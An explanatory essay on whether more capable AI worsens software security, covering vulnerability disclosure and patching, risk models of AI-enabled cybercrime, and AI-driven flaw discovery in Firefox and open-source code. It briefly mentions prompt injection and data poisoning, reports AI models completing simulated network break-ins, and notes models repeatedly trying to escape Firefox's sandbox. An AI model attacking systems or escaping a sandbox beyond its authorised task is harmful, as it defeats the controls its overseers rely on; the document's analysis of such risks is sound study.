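# Whether more capable and more widely used AI will worsen existing safety and security problems in technology

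## Existing security problems and the claim about AI

Computer security, the practice of stopping unauthorised people from reading, changing or disrupting systems, was poor long before modern artificial intelligence (AI). Programs contain mistakes, some of which let outsiders in, and many machines that need repair never get it. Since at least 2018, researchers and governments have warned that AI will make these problems worse, partly because it can do some of an attacker's work and partly because organisations are connecting AI systems to the same fragile software. Other writers expect the opposite, because software owners can use the same tools to find flaws before attackers do.

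Both sides are arguing about what happens between the day a programmer makes a mistake and the day it is gone from the last affected computer. A flaw from late 2025 illustrates the steps in between.

### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system's rules forbid. React2Shell was a vulnerability in React, a free library of code that developers use to build websites. Newer versions of React let a page in a visitor's browser call a function on the website's server. The browser packs the call into a web request, and the server unpacks the request and runs the function. React (2025) reported that a mistake in the unpacking let an attacker with no account on the site send a specially built request and run code of their choosing on the server. A site could be vulnerable even if its developers had written no such functions, as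 long as it supported the wider feature they belong to. The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum on CVSS, the industry's severity scale.

Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw on 29 November to Meta, the company that created React, through its programme for rewarding outsiders who find flaws. Meta's researchers confirmed it the next day. By 1 December there was a fix, and the React team began testing it with hosting companies and other software projects, some of which put temporary defences in place. On 3 December the team published the patch (a software change that removes a vulnerability) and announced the flaw. In this process, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer privately, and the details are made public only after a set time or a patch. The React team still held back some technical details until more sites had the fix.

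The announcement carried the number CVE-2025-55182. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors and the non-profit MITRE runs. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, software vendors, open-source projects and research groups can volunteer to assign the numbers. An entry may be "reserved" before its details are added, and becomes "published" once it has a description and at least one public reference. An entry does not by itself mean that anyone has exploited the flaw.

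After that, thousands of site owners had to install the patch themselves, because a patch protects only the systems on which it is installed. Many had never chosen to use React's server code, which came inside larger packages such as Next.js. React listed seven patched versions of Next.js, one for each release line still in use. Each owner had to find out which line applied, upgrade, and put the rebuilt site online.

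Attackers have opportunities all along this path. They may find and use the flaw before the maintainer has a patch, in which case it is called a zero-day. A private report can also reach the wrong people. The biggest opportunity comes when the flaw is published, because everyone can then learn that it exists, and in open-source software anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the mistake. The attacker then needs an exploit, a working method or program that uses the vulnerability. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports scanning and attempted break-ins within hours of the announcement. Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts from infrastructure with past links to Chinese state groups, according to Security Affairs' *AWS*, and attackers picked up exploit code as soon as others posted it. Within a few days many separate groups were exploiting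 the flaw, according to *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) from JPCERT/CC, Japan's incident response centre. By the end of December, three weeks after disclosure, Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network-equipment maker Cisco, ranked React2Shell as the most targeted vulnerability of the year.

Four days from private report to public patch is about as good as disclosure gets, but it gave sites that had not yet upgraded only a few hours to do so.

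CISA keeps a shorter list for flaws like this one, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. A flaw qualifies if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence shows it has been used in real attacks, and owners have a clear remedy. Failed attempts count as use, even against a decoy, but scanning and demonstration code do not. A KEV entry is therefore good evidence that attackers have tried to exploit a flaw, but weaker evidence that they have harmed anyone. US federal agencies must repair KEV flaws by set deadlines. In June CISA (2026) revised those rules to push fast repair of the most dangerous flaws and let the rest wait. The shortest deadline is now three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*.

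### Why security was poor before AI

Outside government there is usually no deadline for fixing known flaws, and old ones last a very long time. Of the vulnerabilities that attackers targeted most in 2025, 32% were at least ten years old, according to *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old*, Help Net Security's account of the Talos annual review. One flaw, ranked seventh, had been public for twelve years. Talos ranks flaws by how often attackers target them, not by how often the attacks succeed. Probing the internet for an old bug takes little effort, and some of the machines probed must no longer have it, but attackers would probably stop if it never worked.

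Part of the explanation is that owners do not know what software they are running. Log4j is a free component that records a program's activity, and thousands of other software packages contain it. *CSRB Review*, by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, found that after a severe flaw in Log4j came to light in December 2021, many companies could not quickly tell where they were running it. The board called the flaw "endemic" and expected unrepaired copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. Four years later, it was still among the ten most targeted flaws. The board also noted that a volunteer-led community with few resources maintains such code, while large companies build products on it without necessarily paying for its upkeep.

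Other machines cannot be patched because nobody makes a patch for them. Nearly 40% of the most targeted flaws affected devices past their end of life, the date after which the manufacturer stops issuing repairs. Cisco calls such devices "unpatchable", but it also sells the replacements, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the figure. In Cisco's *Inside the Talos 2025 Year in Review*, a staff member explains that customers keep old equipment because critical network devices have often run stably for years and taking them offline can disrupt the business. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, adds other obstacles to patching in the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*: bankrupt manufacturers, rules that make a medical device's software hard to change, and forgotten servers.

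When a company fails to protect its records, the customers in those records face the identity theft, as Newman points out. Similarly, when a firm sells faulty software, much of the harm falls on others, and buyers can rarely judge a product's security before they buy it. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the party who causes it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute poor safety in many industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, to the same cause. They argue that the race to cut corners ended once regulation made firms bear the cost, and that this is easier to achieve where people can trace a harm to a product, as with a car crash, than where they cannot, as with social media. The harm from a stolen password that a criminal uses a year later seems similarly hard to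 trace.

The backlog was growing before the surge of newly found flaws in 2026. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports the main figures from Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which covers the year to October 2025. Organisations fully repaired 26% of the KEV flaws on their systems, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers got in through exploits in 31% of breaches, up from 20%. Verizon's researchers blame this more on the failure to keep up with patching than on AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, though they expect new models to make it worse. Cisco Talos' *Year in Review* gives AI a larger role, reporting that AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps with little human input, have shortened the time attackers need to build an exploit.

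### Capability, deployment scale and authority

AI systems can become more capable, more integrated or more widespread separately, and these changes matter at different stages in the life of a flaw. Warnings about AI often present them as happening together. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) begins with systems becoming "more capable, integrated, and widespread", and soon afterwards attributes the growth of risk to capability.

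Capability is what a model can do at a given task, regardless of who uses it or where it runs. It determines whether a model could have spotted React's decoding mistake or written an exploit after reading the patch. Deployment scale is how many people, organisations and tasks an AI system serves. A less capable model used by ten thousand criminals may cause more break-ins than a more capable one that never leaves a laboratory. Authority is the data, tools and rights to act that people have given an AI system. An assistant that holds the password to a customer database is a liability if an attacker takes over its server, even if the assistant isn't very capable.

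Narayanan and Kapoor draw a related distinction between capability and power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that capabilities will keep rising but think people can still stop capability from turning into power. They borrow several methods from computer security, including least privilege, the rule that each user or program gets only the access its task requires. This rule limits what an organisation's own AI systems can access, but it does much less to limit a model run by an attacker, which has whatever access the attacker manages to steal.

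### Three rival claims

One claim is that AI adds a separate set of risks, which would exist even if ordinary software had no flaws. Hidden instructions in a document can hijack a model's output (prompt injection), and corrupted training data can teach it the wrong thing (data poisoning). A system may also pursue goals that its developers never intended. Rescorla (2026) distinguishes these failures of AI systems from attackers' use of AI as a tool. If AI only added separate risks, harm would rise with the amount of AI in use and would be much the same at a firm that patches promptly as at one that never does. Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* reports that AI-related CVEs rose from 168 to 330 in a year, but this is weak evidence for the claim. Talos searched for product names and technical terms, so the count could include ordinary bugs in machine-learning libraries, and many weaknesses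 specific to models never receive a CVE.

The compounding claim is that AI and an existing weakness together cause more harm than the sum of what each would cause alone. Suppose that slow patching alone leads to ten break-ins a year in some industry, and that attackers with AI would manage five if every firm patched promptly. The harm would be compounding if the two together led to forty break-ins, rather than the fifteen that simple addition would give. Newman's essay for the Center for AI Safety sets out this view in full. He argues that power grids and water systems have escaped disaster more because capable states hold back than because the systems are secure, a condition he calls a "cyberattack overhang". AI could give groups with less reason for restraint the ability to exploit the same weaknesses.

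Finally, some hold that total harm will be lower with AI than it would have been without it. This can be true even if AI creates some new dangers and worsens some old ones, provided defenders gain more than attackers. Newman concedes that, in principle, a system with no vulnerabilities would keep out even an ideal attacker. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* describes a future in which AI tools routinely find and repair flaws as software is written, but leaves open how good AI will become at writing secure code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious because work on AI for defence can also speed up attacks, and the balance between the two may shift in ways that are hard to predict.

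### Where the claim came from

The warning took its familiar form in February 2018, when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al.) distinguished the "expansion of existing threats" from the "introduction of new threats". Expansion meant more people able to carry out a given attack, a faster rate of attack and a wider range of targets, all of which the paper derived from lower costs. AI systems can do some tasks more cheaply than people, so attackers who could not afford the labour can now join in. Copies of a system can repeat the task, so attackers who already had the means can strike more often. Cheaper attacks also make poorer victims worth targeting. An attack that costs $1,000 and succeeds one time in a hundred pays only against victims who would yield more than $100,000. If the cost falls to $10, the threshold drops to $1,000.

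Brundage and colleagues expected all this only if adequate defences did not develop, and they did not settle whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run. Expansion is also a broader idea than compounding, because cheaper attacks could do more harm even to well-kept systems. One of their hypothetical scenarios is closer to compounding. In it, large companies use AI to find flaws and become safer, but a year or two later criminals adopt the same methods and release ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Fully patched computers mostly resist it, but it infects hundreds of millions of older phones, laptops and household devices.

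In 2023 the British government similarly judged that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, was "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones" (*Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*). In the same assessment, it expected AI to introduce some vulnerabilities and to improve digital defences, which partly supports each rival claim. The government forecast only as far as 2025 and rated the full automation of hacking by then as "unlikely", which on its scale means a 25 to 35% chance.

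### The opposing starting point

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a technology's benefits and risks come mainly from its deployment. They say deployment is slow where mistakes have serious consequences, because organisations want proof of reliability before they hand over important decisions. They also argue that defenders can use AI to continually test their own systems and fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. Google, for instance, has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software. Training models to refuse such work would, in their view, take the tool away from defenders, while determined attackers could train their own models. They would place the main protections in email filters, browsers and operating systems, which already work against human attackers.

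The argument is strongest for an organisation that controls its code and can install a fix the same day. It is much weaker for a router whose maker stopped issuing patches years ago, where finding the flaw first gives the owner little more than a reason to replace the device. Slow adoption can also delay defenders as well as attackers. A hospital or a water company may take years to approve an AI security tool, while a criminal group has no approval process. The UK government expected criminals to adopt generative AI at about the same pace as everyone else, with some groups adopting it early.

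## How risk can change with capability and scale

An AI system can become more reliable and still cause more harm in total, if people use it enough. The arithmetic is short:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of failure per use × loss per failure

Expected harm is the average loss per day or per year over a long run. The same formula works for attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies it to cybercrime by counting attempted attacks instead of uses and treating each successful attack as a failure.

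Suppose an AI system carries out 10 million tasks a day and makes one damaging mistake per million tasks, or 10 a day. The developer then releases a version that is five times safer, making one damaging mistake per 5 million tasks, but customers use it twenty times as much. At 200 million tasks a day, the new version makes 40 damaging mistakes. It would have to be more than twenty times safer than the old version to bring the daily count below 10.

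Whether those 40 failures a day make things worse depends on what the extra 190 million tasks replaced. If those tasks are new activity, there are 30 more failures a day than before. If people used to do them by hand and made one damaging mistake per million tasks, there were 190 human mistakes a day on top of 10 AI failures, and the new version has cut the total by four-fifths. A count of AI failures alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

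### Rate, count and worst case

In the example, the failure rate fell by 80% while the number of failures quadrupled. A company deciding whether to hand one more task to AI should look at the rate, but the number matters more to a national response centre, which has to deal with every failure.

The severity of the worst failures also matters. Forty failures a day at $1,000 each cost $40,000 a day. One failure of $40 million every thousand days costs the same on average, but a firm that could budget for the daily losses might not survive the large one. Risk analysts therefore draw a loss exceedance curve, which gives the chance that a year's losses will exceed any chosen amount. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) describes one way to build it, which is to simulate the year many times, draw a loss for each break-in, and count how often the total exceeds a given sum. The losses come from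 a log-normal distribution, in which most are modest and a few are very large. According to the paper, this still understates the most extreme losses, so the curve is least reliable for disasters.

Heavier use also makes rare disasters more likely. Suppose one task in 10 billion causes a catastrophe. At 10 million tasks a day, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year is about 31%. If a new version is five times less likely to cause one per task but handles twenty times as many tasks, the chance rises to about 77%. This calculation assumes that tasks fail independently. But copies of one model can fail together for the same reason, which can cause far more failures on the worst day without changing the daily average.

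*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a small survey of experts who estimated both the expected damage from worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, and the chance of a very costly attack. When the experts assumed that AI with the relevant capability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of the year's expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. With estimates this high, a few very large worms probably account for much of the expected damage, so a year without one would look reassuring even if the experts were right.

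### When the factors multiply and when they offset

AI can compound an existing weakness when each raises a different factor in a risk, because the factors multiply. Suppose an industry has ten break-ins a year, slow patching would double the chance that an attack succeeds, and AI would double the number of attacks. Either change alone would raise the total to twenty break-ins. Both together would raise it to forty, compared with thirty if their separate effects were simply added.

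AI may not compound an existing weakness when both affect the same factor, such as an attack's chance of success. If every attacker knows a router's factory password, a more skilled attacker can hardly improve on a chance of success that is already near 100%. AI could make relatively more difference to well-secured systems, because they have more protection to lose. One factor can also fall while another rises. If AI doubles the number of attacks but helps defenders halve the share that succeed, the number of break-ins stays the same.

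Most attacks have several steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If an attack has five steps that each work half the time, it succeeds about 3% of the time. If each step instead works 60% of the time, the attack succeeds nearly 8% of the time, so a modest gain at each step makes it about two and a half times as likely to work. But if one step stays close to impossible, improving the others barely raises the overall chance of success.

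In tests on a simulated company network, AI models' chance of a complete break-in stayed near zero through most of their improvement and then rose quickly. Anterola and colleagues collect results from these tests, in which a complete break-in takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never finished in ten attempts. Two months later, GPT-5.5 averaged 22 steps and finished twice in ten attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged the same number of steps and finished six times.

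Defenders can exploit the same structure by blocking a single step that the attacker cannot avoid. Any particular way of getting in is rarely such a step, because attackers often have several to choose from. Suppose that a fraudulent email works 20% of the time and an unpatched flaw works 10% of the time. An attacker who tries both gets in 28% of the time, and patching the flaw only lowers this to 20%.

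Greater capability can raise or lower each factor. It usually lowers the chance of failure on an ordinary task, though people may respond by giving the model harder tasks. It raises the chance that an attack succeeds, unless the defender's tools improve as much. It tends to increase the number of uses, because a better tool attracts more users, both honest and criminal. The loss per failure depends heavily on how much authority the model has, though a capable model that detects an intrusion early can keep the loss small.

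Estimates used to decide how to release a model need a separate term for deployment scale. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm from a model by an exposure factor, which they set to 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers. Restricting access to vetted customers lowers the factor. Publishing the model's parameters can raise it above 1, since anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. On their central figures, a company with a model like Mythos Preview would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. That percentage is only illustrative, because they chose most of the inputs themselves and scaled the result to an estimate of global cybercrime losses whose 90% range is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

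### When better AI leads a firm to use less of it

In the examples so far, the number of uses was simply given. In practice firms choose how much AI to use, and they may choose less of it as the risks grow. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on protecting it. The firm's profit is

π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)]λαθ − d

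The firm chooses α, how widely it deploys AI, and d, what it spends on security. It takes the other three quantities as given:

- θ is the capability of the AI system.
- μ is the firm's readiness to use AI, for instance through standardised processes and redesigned work.
- λ is the severity of a breach, which is lower if the firm has separated its systems and limited access to them.

The first term of the formula is the benefit from AI. The second, α²/2, is the cost of fitting AI into the organisation, which rises faster as deployment increases. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance of a breach through the AI systems, which rises with deployment (α) and falls with security spending (d). If a breach happens, the damage is λαθ. These are all index numbers, so only their relative sizes are meaningful.

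In Choi's model, damage grows with capability (θ) because Choi assumes that firms whose controls lag behind give more capable systems more authority, such as access to more data and the right to act in more places. Capability alone does not make a breach worse in the model. Surveys in which most firms report giving AI agents more access than they need are consistent with this assumption, but they do not show that access grows with capability.

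To find the best security spending, hold deployment fixed and consider one more unit of d. It reduces the expected loss by λθα²/(α + d)² and costs 1. The firm should keep spending until the saving equals the cost, which happens when α + d = α√(λθ). Rearranged, this is

d = α(√(λθ) − 1)

The formula holds when λθ is above 1. At lower values, even the first unit of spending would return less than it costs, so the firm spends nothing on this kind of security.

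Putting the best d into the chance of a breach turns α/(α + d) into 1/√(λθ). A firm with more capable AI therefore suffers breaches less often, because it has more to lose and protects itself better. Its expected loss is α√(λθ), and its security spending is α√(λθ) − α. Subtracting both from the benefits leaves

π = [θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)]α − α²/2

Profit is highest where one more unit of deployment adds nothing, which gives

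α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

In this result, greater capability raises deployment through the term θ, because better AI is more useful, and lowers it through the term 2√(λθ), because better AI costs more to protect and to lose control of. While θ is smaller than λ, the second term grows faster, so each improvement in AI leads the firm to deploy less, which Choi calls the "deployment paradox". Once θ passes λ, deployment rises again. The paradox occurs only if λ is above 1. The model also requires λ to be below μ + 1, since otherwise breaches can be so costly that the firm uses no AI at all.

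A firm with λ = 4 and μ = 4 meets both conditions. The formulas give these values at three levels of capability:

| Capability (θ) | Deployment if there were no cyber risk | Best deployment (α) | Security spending (d) | Chance of a breach | Damage from a breach | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 1/4 | 16 | 4 |
| 9 | 13 | 2 | 10 | 1/6 | 72 | 12 |

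As capability rises from 1 to 9, the firm's deployment of AI falls from 2 to 1 and then returns to 2. At capability 9, the firm makes the same profit as at capability 1 and is a third as likely to suffer a breach. But its expected loss is three times as high, because a breach does nine times the damage.

The paradox depends on more capable systems also being given more authority. Choi also works out the case where authority does not grow with capability, so a breach costs λα however capable the system is. The best deployment is then θ + μ + 1 − 2√λ, and the same firm would choose deployment levels of 2, 5 and 10 as capability rises. At capability 9, its profit is 50 instead of 2.

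Under the same formulas, with authority held down, the expected loss at capability 9 is 20, compared with 12 in the table. The loss per unit of deployment is a third as large, but the firm deploys five times as much, so growth in use outweighs the gain in safety, as it did with the 200 million tasks. The firm is far better off, but anyone who looked only at losses from breaches would conclude that its controls had failed.

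So far the firm has counted only its own losses. Suppose that every dollar it loses in a breach costs its customers and others a further 25 cents. Choi's formula for the social optimum then gives deployment of about 1.5, 0.1 and 0.6, below the 2, 1 and 2 that the firm prefers. A firm can therefore limit deployment because of cyber risk and still deploy more than is good for everyone else.

To compare industries, Choi sets λ from IBM's figures for the average cost of a data breach. In the model, retail and industrial firms accept one particular upgrade to a more capable system, while financial and healthcare firms reject it. The dividing line is partly arbitrary because Choi chose the scale on which λ equals 1 for a breach of average cost. No dataset yet records how much authority firms give to AI systems of different capability, so the model's central assumption remains untested.

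The model also leaves out attackers' responses to better AI, which could widen the range in which firms cut back, and any help AI gives a firm in monitoring its systems or managing access, which would narrow it. It leaves out competition too. A firm whose rivals have already adopted a system might adopt it as well, even if it would rather refuse.

### Estimates of AI's effect on cybercrime

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to put dollar values on the factors for real kinds of attack. They combined types of attacker, target and method, then kept the combinations that were common in the past, realistic, likely to change with AI and different enough from one another. This left nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs who trick small companies into paying false invoices to state agencies that steal secrets. In two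 pairs of scenarios, the same kind of attacker has a small target in one and a large target in the other, to see whether AI would help criminals move up to better-defended victims.

Each scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Murray and colleagues divided the attacks into steps using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and required the attacker to succeed at every step. They first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, using incident data, case studies and expert review. Much of the data was two or three years old, which suited this estimate because few criminals were using AI then.

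Estimating how AI would change the factors was harder. The researchers used two sets of test problems: Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For each of a series of increasingly difficult tasks, they asked experts to suppose that attackers had an AI system able to solve it, and to estimate each factor again with a lowest and highest plausible value. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. These experts gave their estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again.

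This took so much effort that human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the others, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the estimates to produce a spread of possible annual losses for each scenario.

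In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025 than without AI. The largest proportional rise was in phishing by amateurs, who can use AI to write personalised emails and gather information about victims. The estimates rose significantly further at "saturation", when AI can reliably solve every task in both tests. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, so the direction of change is the more useful result.

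The estimated loss from ransomware attacks on large companies and from state espionage fell when attackers used 2025 AI tools. The simulated experts' reasoning was that these tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Their ranges were also narrower and more even than the baseline's, which removes some of the very large values and lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. The fall is therefore poor evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

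No single factor was the main cause of the increase in risk in every scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, although the 2018 warning about malicious use predicted that AI would let existing attackers strike more often. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would raise the chance of arrest and that attackers lacked the infrastructure for them.

The estimates are very uncertain. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. The two groups nearly agreed on the chance that each step would succeed, with an average difference of 6%, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps grow when the estimates are multiplied together. If the estimates for the number of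 attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each 70% lower, the total is about 37 times smaller.

The human experts' average was also higher than the middle half of their simulated outcomes, because a minority of very bad outcomes pulled it up. The spread of their estimates was more lopsided for more capable AI. Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

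Saturation is closer than it was when the study appeared. According to Anterola and colleagues, the best score on Cybench was about 93% by July 2026. They dropped it as a measure for that reason, but still listed BountyBench as unsolved. Losses have not necessarily risen as the experts predicted, because the study assumed that every attacker in a scenario had unrestricted use of the AI system and that defenders did not adapt.

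### What risk models cannot yet do

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed models of this kind. Malcolm Murray co-wrote both papers, so some of the criticism comes from the modellers themselves.

The most basic problem with AI risk models is that nobody can check them against real events. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not occurred. Even for ordinary cybercrime, estimates of the damage differ, and public lists of vulnerabilities seldom record whether AI played a part. It will also get harder to estimate what would have happened without AI, because attackers are adopting it in ways that outsiders cannot see.

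Most models also treat their inputs as independent, mainly because estimating how they are related is so laborious. Five inputs have ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs have forty-five. Assuming independence can greatly understate the risk. Suppose harm is the product of three factors, and AI is equally likely to double each one or leave it unchanged. If the factors are independent, the chance that harm rises eightfold is one in eight. If one underlying skill drives all three, the chance is one in two, and harm is multiplied by 4.5 on average instead of about 3.4. Jackson and colleagues think such links are likely, since a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Murray and colleagues preserved some of the links by drawing all the factors in each simulated outcome from the same expert.

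A typical risk model also describes a single moment, with one likely route of attack against a fixed defence. In practice, defenders may respond within hours, and both sides change their methods from month to month. Modellers could include these reactions, but each would require guessing more inputs. Some participants doubted that the extra detail was worth adding while the data remained so limited.

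The workshop suggested reading many current estimates as lower bounds on the total risk, because no set of scenarios covers every kind of attack. That seems to put too much trust in the estimates. Leaving out scenarios makes the total too low, but leaving out better defences and working safeguards makes it too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

The inputs also have weaknesses. A test score shows that a model has a capability, but not how often criminals will use it or with what result. Experts use their judgement to estimate the rest, but few people know both AI and cybersecurity well enough to do this. Language models cost less than experts, but using them to estimate the risk from language models is circular, and participants worried that more capable models might bias their answers.

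Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models on different assumptions and comparing them. Two models may give very different estimates of annual losses but still show that the same countermeasure would help most, which is often what a decision-maker needs to know. They also suggest testing parts of a model by experiment, for example by measuring how much better novices do at a hacking task with AI than without it. RAND, a US research institute, has published a study of this general kind, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Experiments can settle only some of a model's inputs, because researchers cannot recruit a state intelligence agency to test how well it spies with and without AI.

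## Finding flaws in existing software

Researchers can measure how well AI finds software flaws more directly than they can measure most inputs to a risk model, because the people who maintain a program can check whether a suspected flaw is real. The number of flaws found with AI rose sharply in 2026. People still disagree about how much of the rise comes from better models and how much from greater search effort.

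### Older methods of search

In manual review, an expert reads the code and looks for mistakes. This can uncover almost any kind of flaw, but experts are scarce and a web browser has millions of lines of code. Static analysis is faster. It uses a program to search the code, without running it, for patterns that often cause problems, such as text from a website visitor reaching a database command unchecked. It tends to raise many false alarms, and it finds only patterns that someone has described in advance. Fuzzing means running a program on millions of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. A crash is strong evidence of a flaw, but random inputs rarely reach code that runs only under unusual conditions.

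Some flaws cause no crash, so a fuzzer has nothing to detect. The Next Web describes a login check that passed every traditional scanner, although the programmer had written in an exception that defeated the check's purpose. A language model can compare what the code does with what the programmer apparently meant it to do, as a human reviewer would.

### What a language model adds

FFmpeg, a free library that nearly every major video service relies on, contained a flaw that fuzzers and human reviewers missed for 16 years. Its decoder splits each frame of video into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. In that table, the number 65,535 means "no slice". But the decoder did not limit the number of slices, so a frame with enough of them would have a slice numbered 65,535, and the decoder would write data outside the memory set aside for it. Ordinary videos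 have a handful of slices per frame, and the random changes that fuzzers make are very unlikely to produce 65,000. Someone reading the code can spot the conflict without having such a video.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found this flaw in early 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the search. Researchers at Anthropic put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection and asked the model, in effect, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, identifies possible flaws, runs the program to test them, and repeats this until it either stops without a result or can write a report with a working demonstration.

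The researchers gave each copy of the model a different file so that the copies could search in parallel. They had the model rank the files beforehand, so the search began with those that handle data from the internet or check users' identities and ended with files of fixed constants. Another copy then reviewed each report and discarded real but trivial bugs.

A thousand AI runs searching for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total. They produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash a machine over the network. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the total is the fairer measure of the cost of finding the flaw.

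Testing each guess matters because models that only read code raise too many false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had that problem when it tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Testing works best for memory errors, where a program reads or writes memory it should not, because a standard tool detects them reliably. This is partly why Carlini and colleagues concentrated on these errors. The team's very low rate of false alarms may not carry over to flaws like the faulty login check, which no such tool can confirm.

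### The Firefox work

The search for flaws in Firefox is unusually well documented because both Anthropic, which did the searching, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, have published figures. In early 2026 Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files of Firefox code with Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Anthropic found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as it fixed in all of 2025.

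All 112 reports described real bugs, as Carlini and colleagues point out, but most were not security flaws. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs, of which only 22 were vulnerabilities. A "true positive" in this field can mean merely that the program misbehaves.

Mozilla built its own system for finding bugs on top of its existing fuzzing tools, using Opus 4.6 at first and later Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview identified 271 of the security bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of these high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April it fixed 423 security bugs, including these 271, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of the other 152, and Mozilla's staff found the remaining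 111 with a mixture of AI and older methods.

The 271 bugs are more than ten times the number Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic cites this increase as evidence for the newer model, but Mozilla credits both the models and its own improved techniques. Between the two releases, it had learned to run many searches at once, remove duplicates and feed the results to its engineers.

A high severity rating also doesn't mean that an attacker could use the flaw to break in. Mozilla bases the rating on the type of crash and generally doesn't check whether anyone could write an exploit. Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, a closed-off process with few rights, so an attacker usually needs to exploit several flaws in sequence. Mozilla's logs show that the models repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox by a route that Mozilla's engineers had closed with an earlier design change.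 Those attempts failed, which is some evidence that older defences still work against newer tools.

### Project Glasswing and similar programmes

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws before similar models became widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic published only the combined total for all partners, so outsiders cannot check it.

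Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and collected 23,019 suspected flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as both real and severe.

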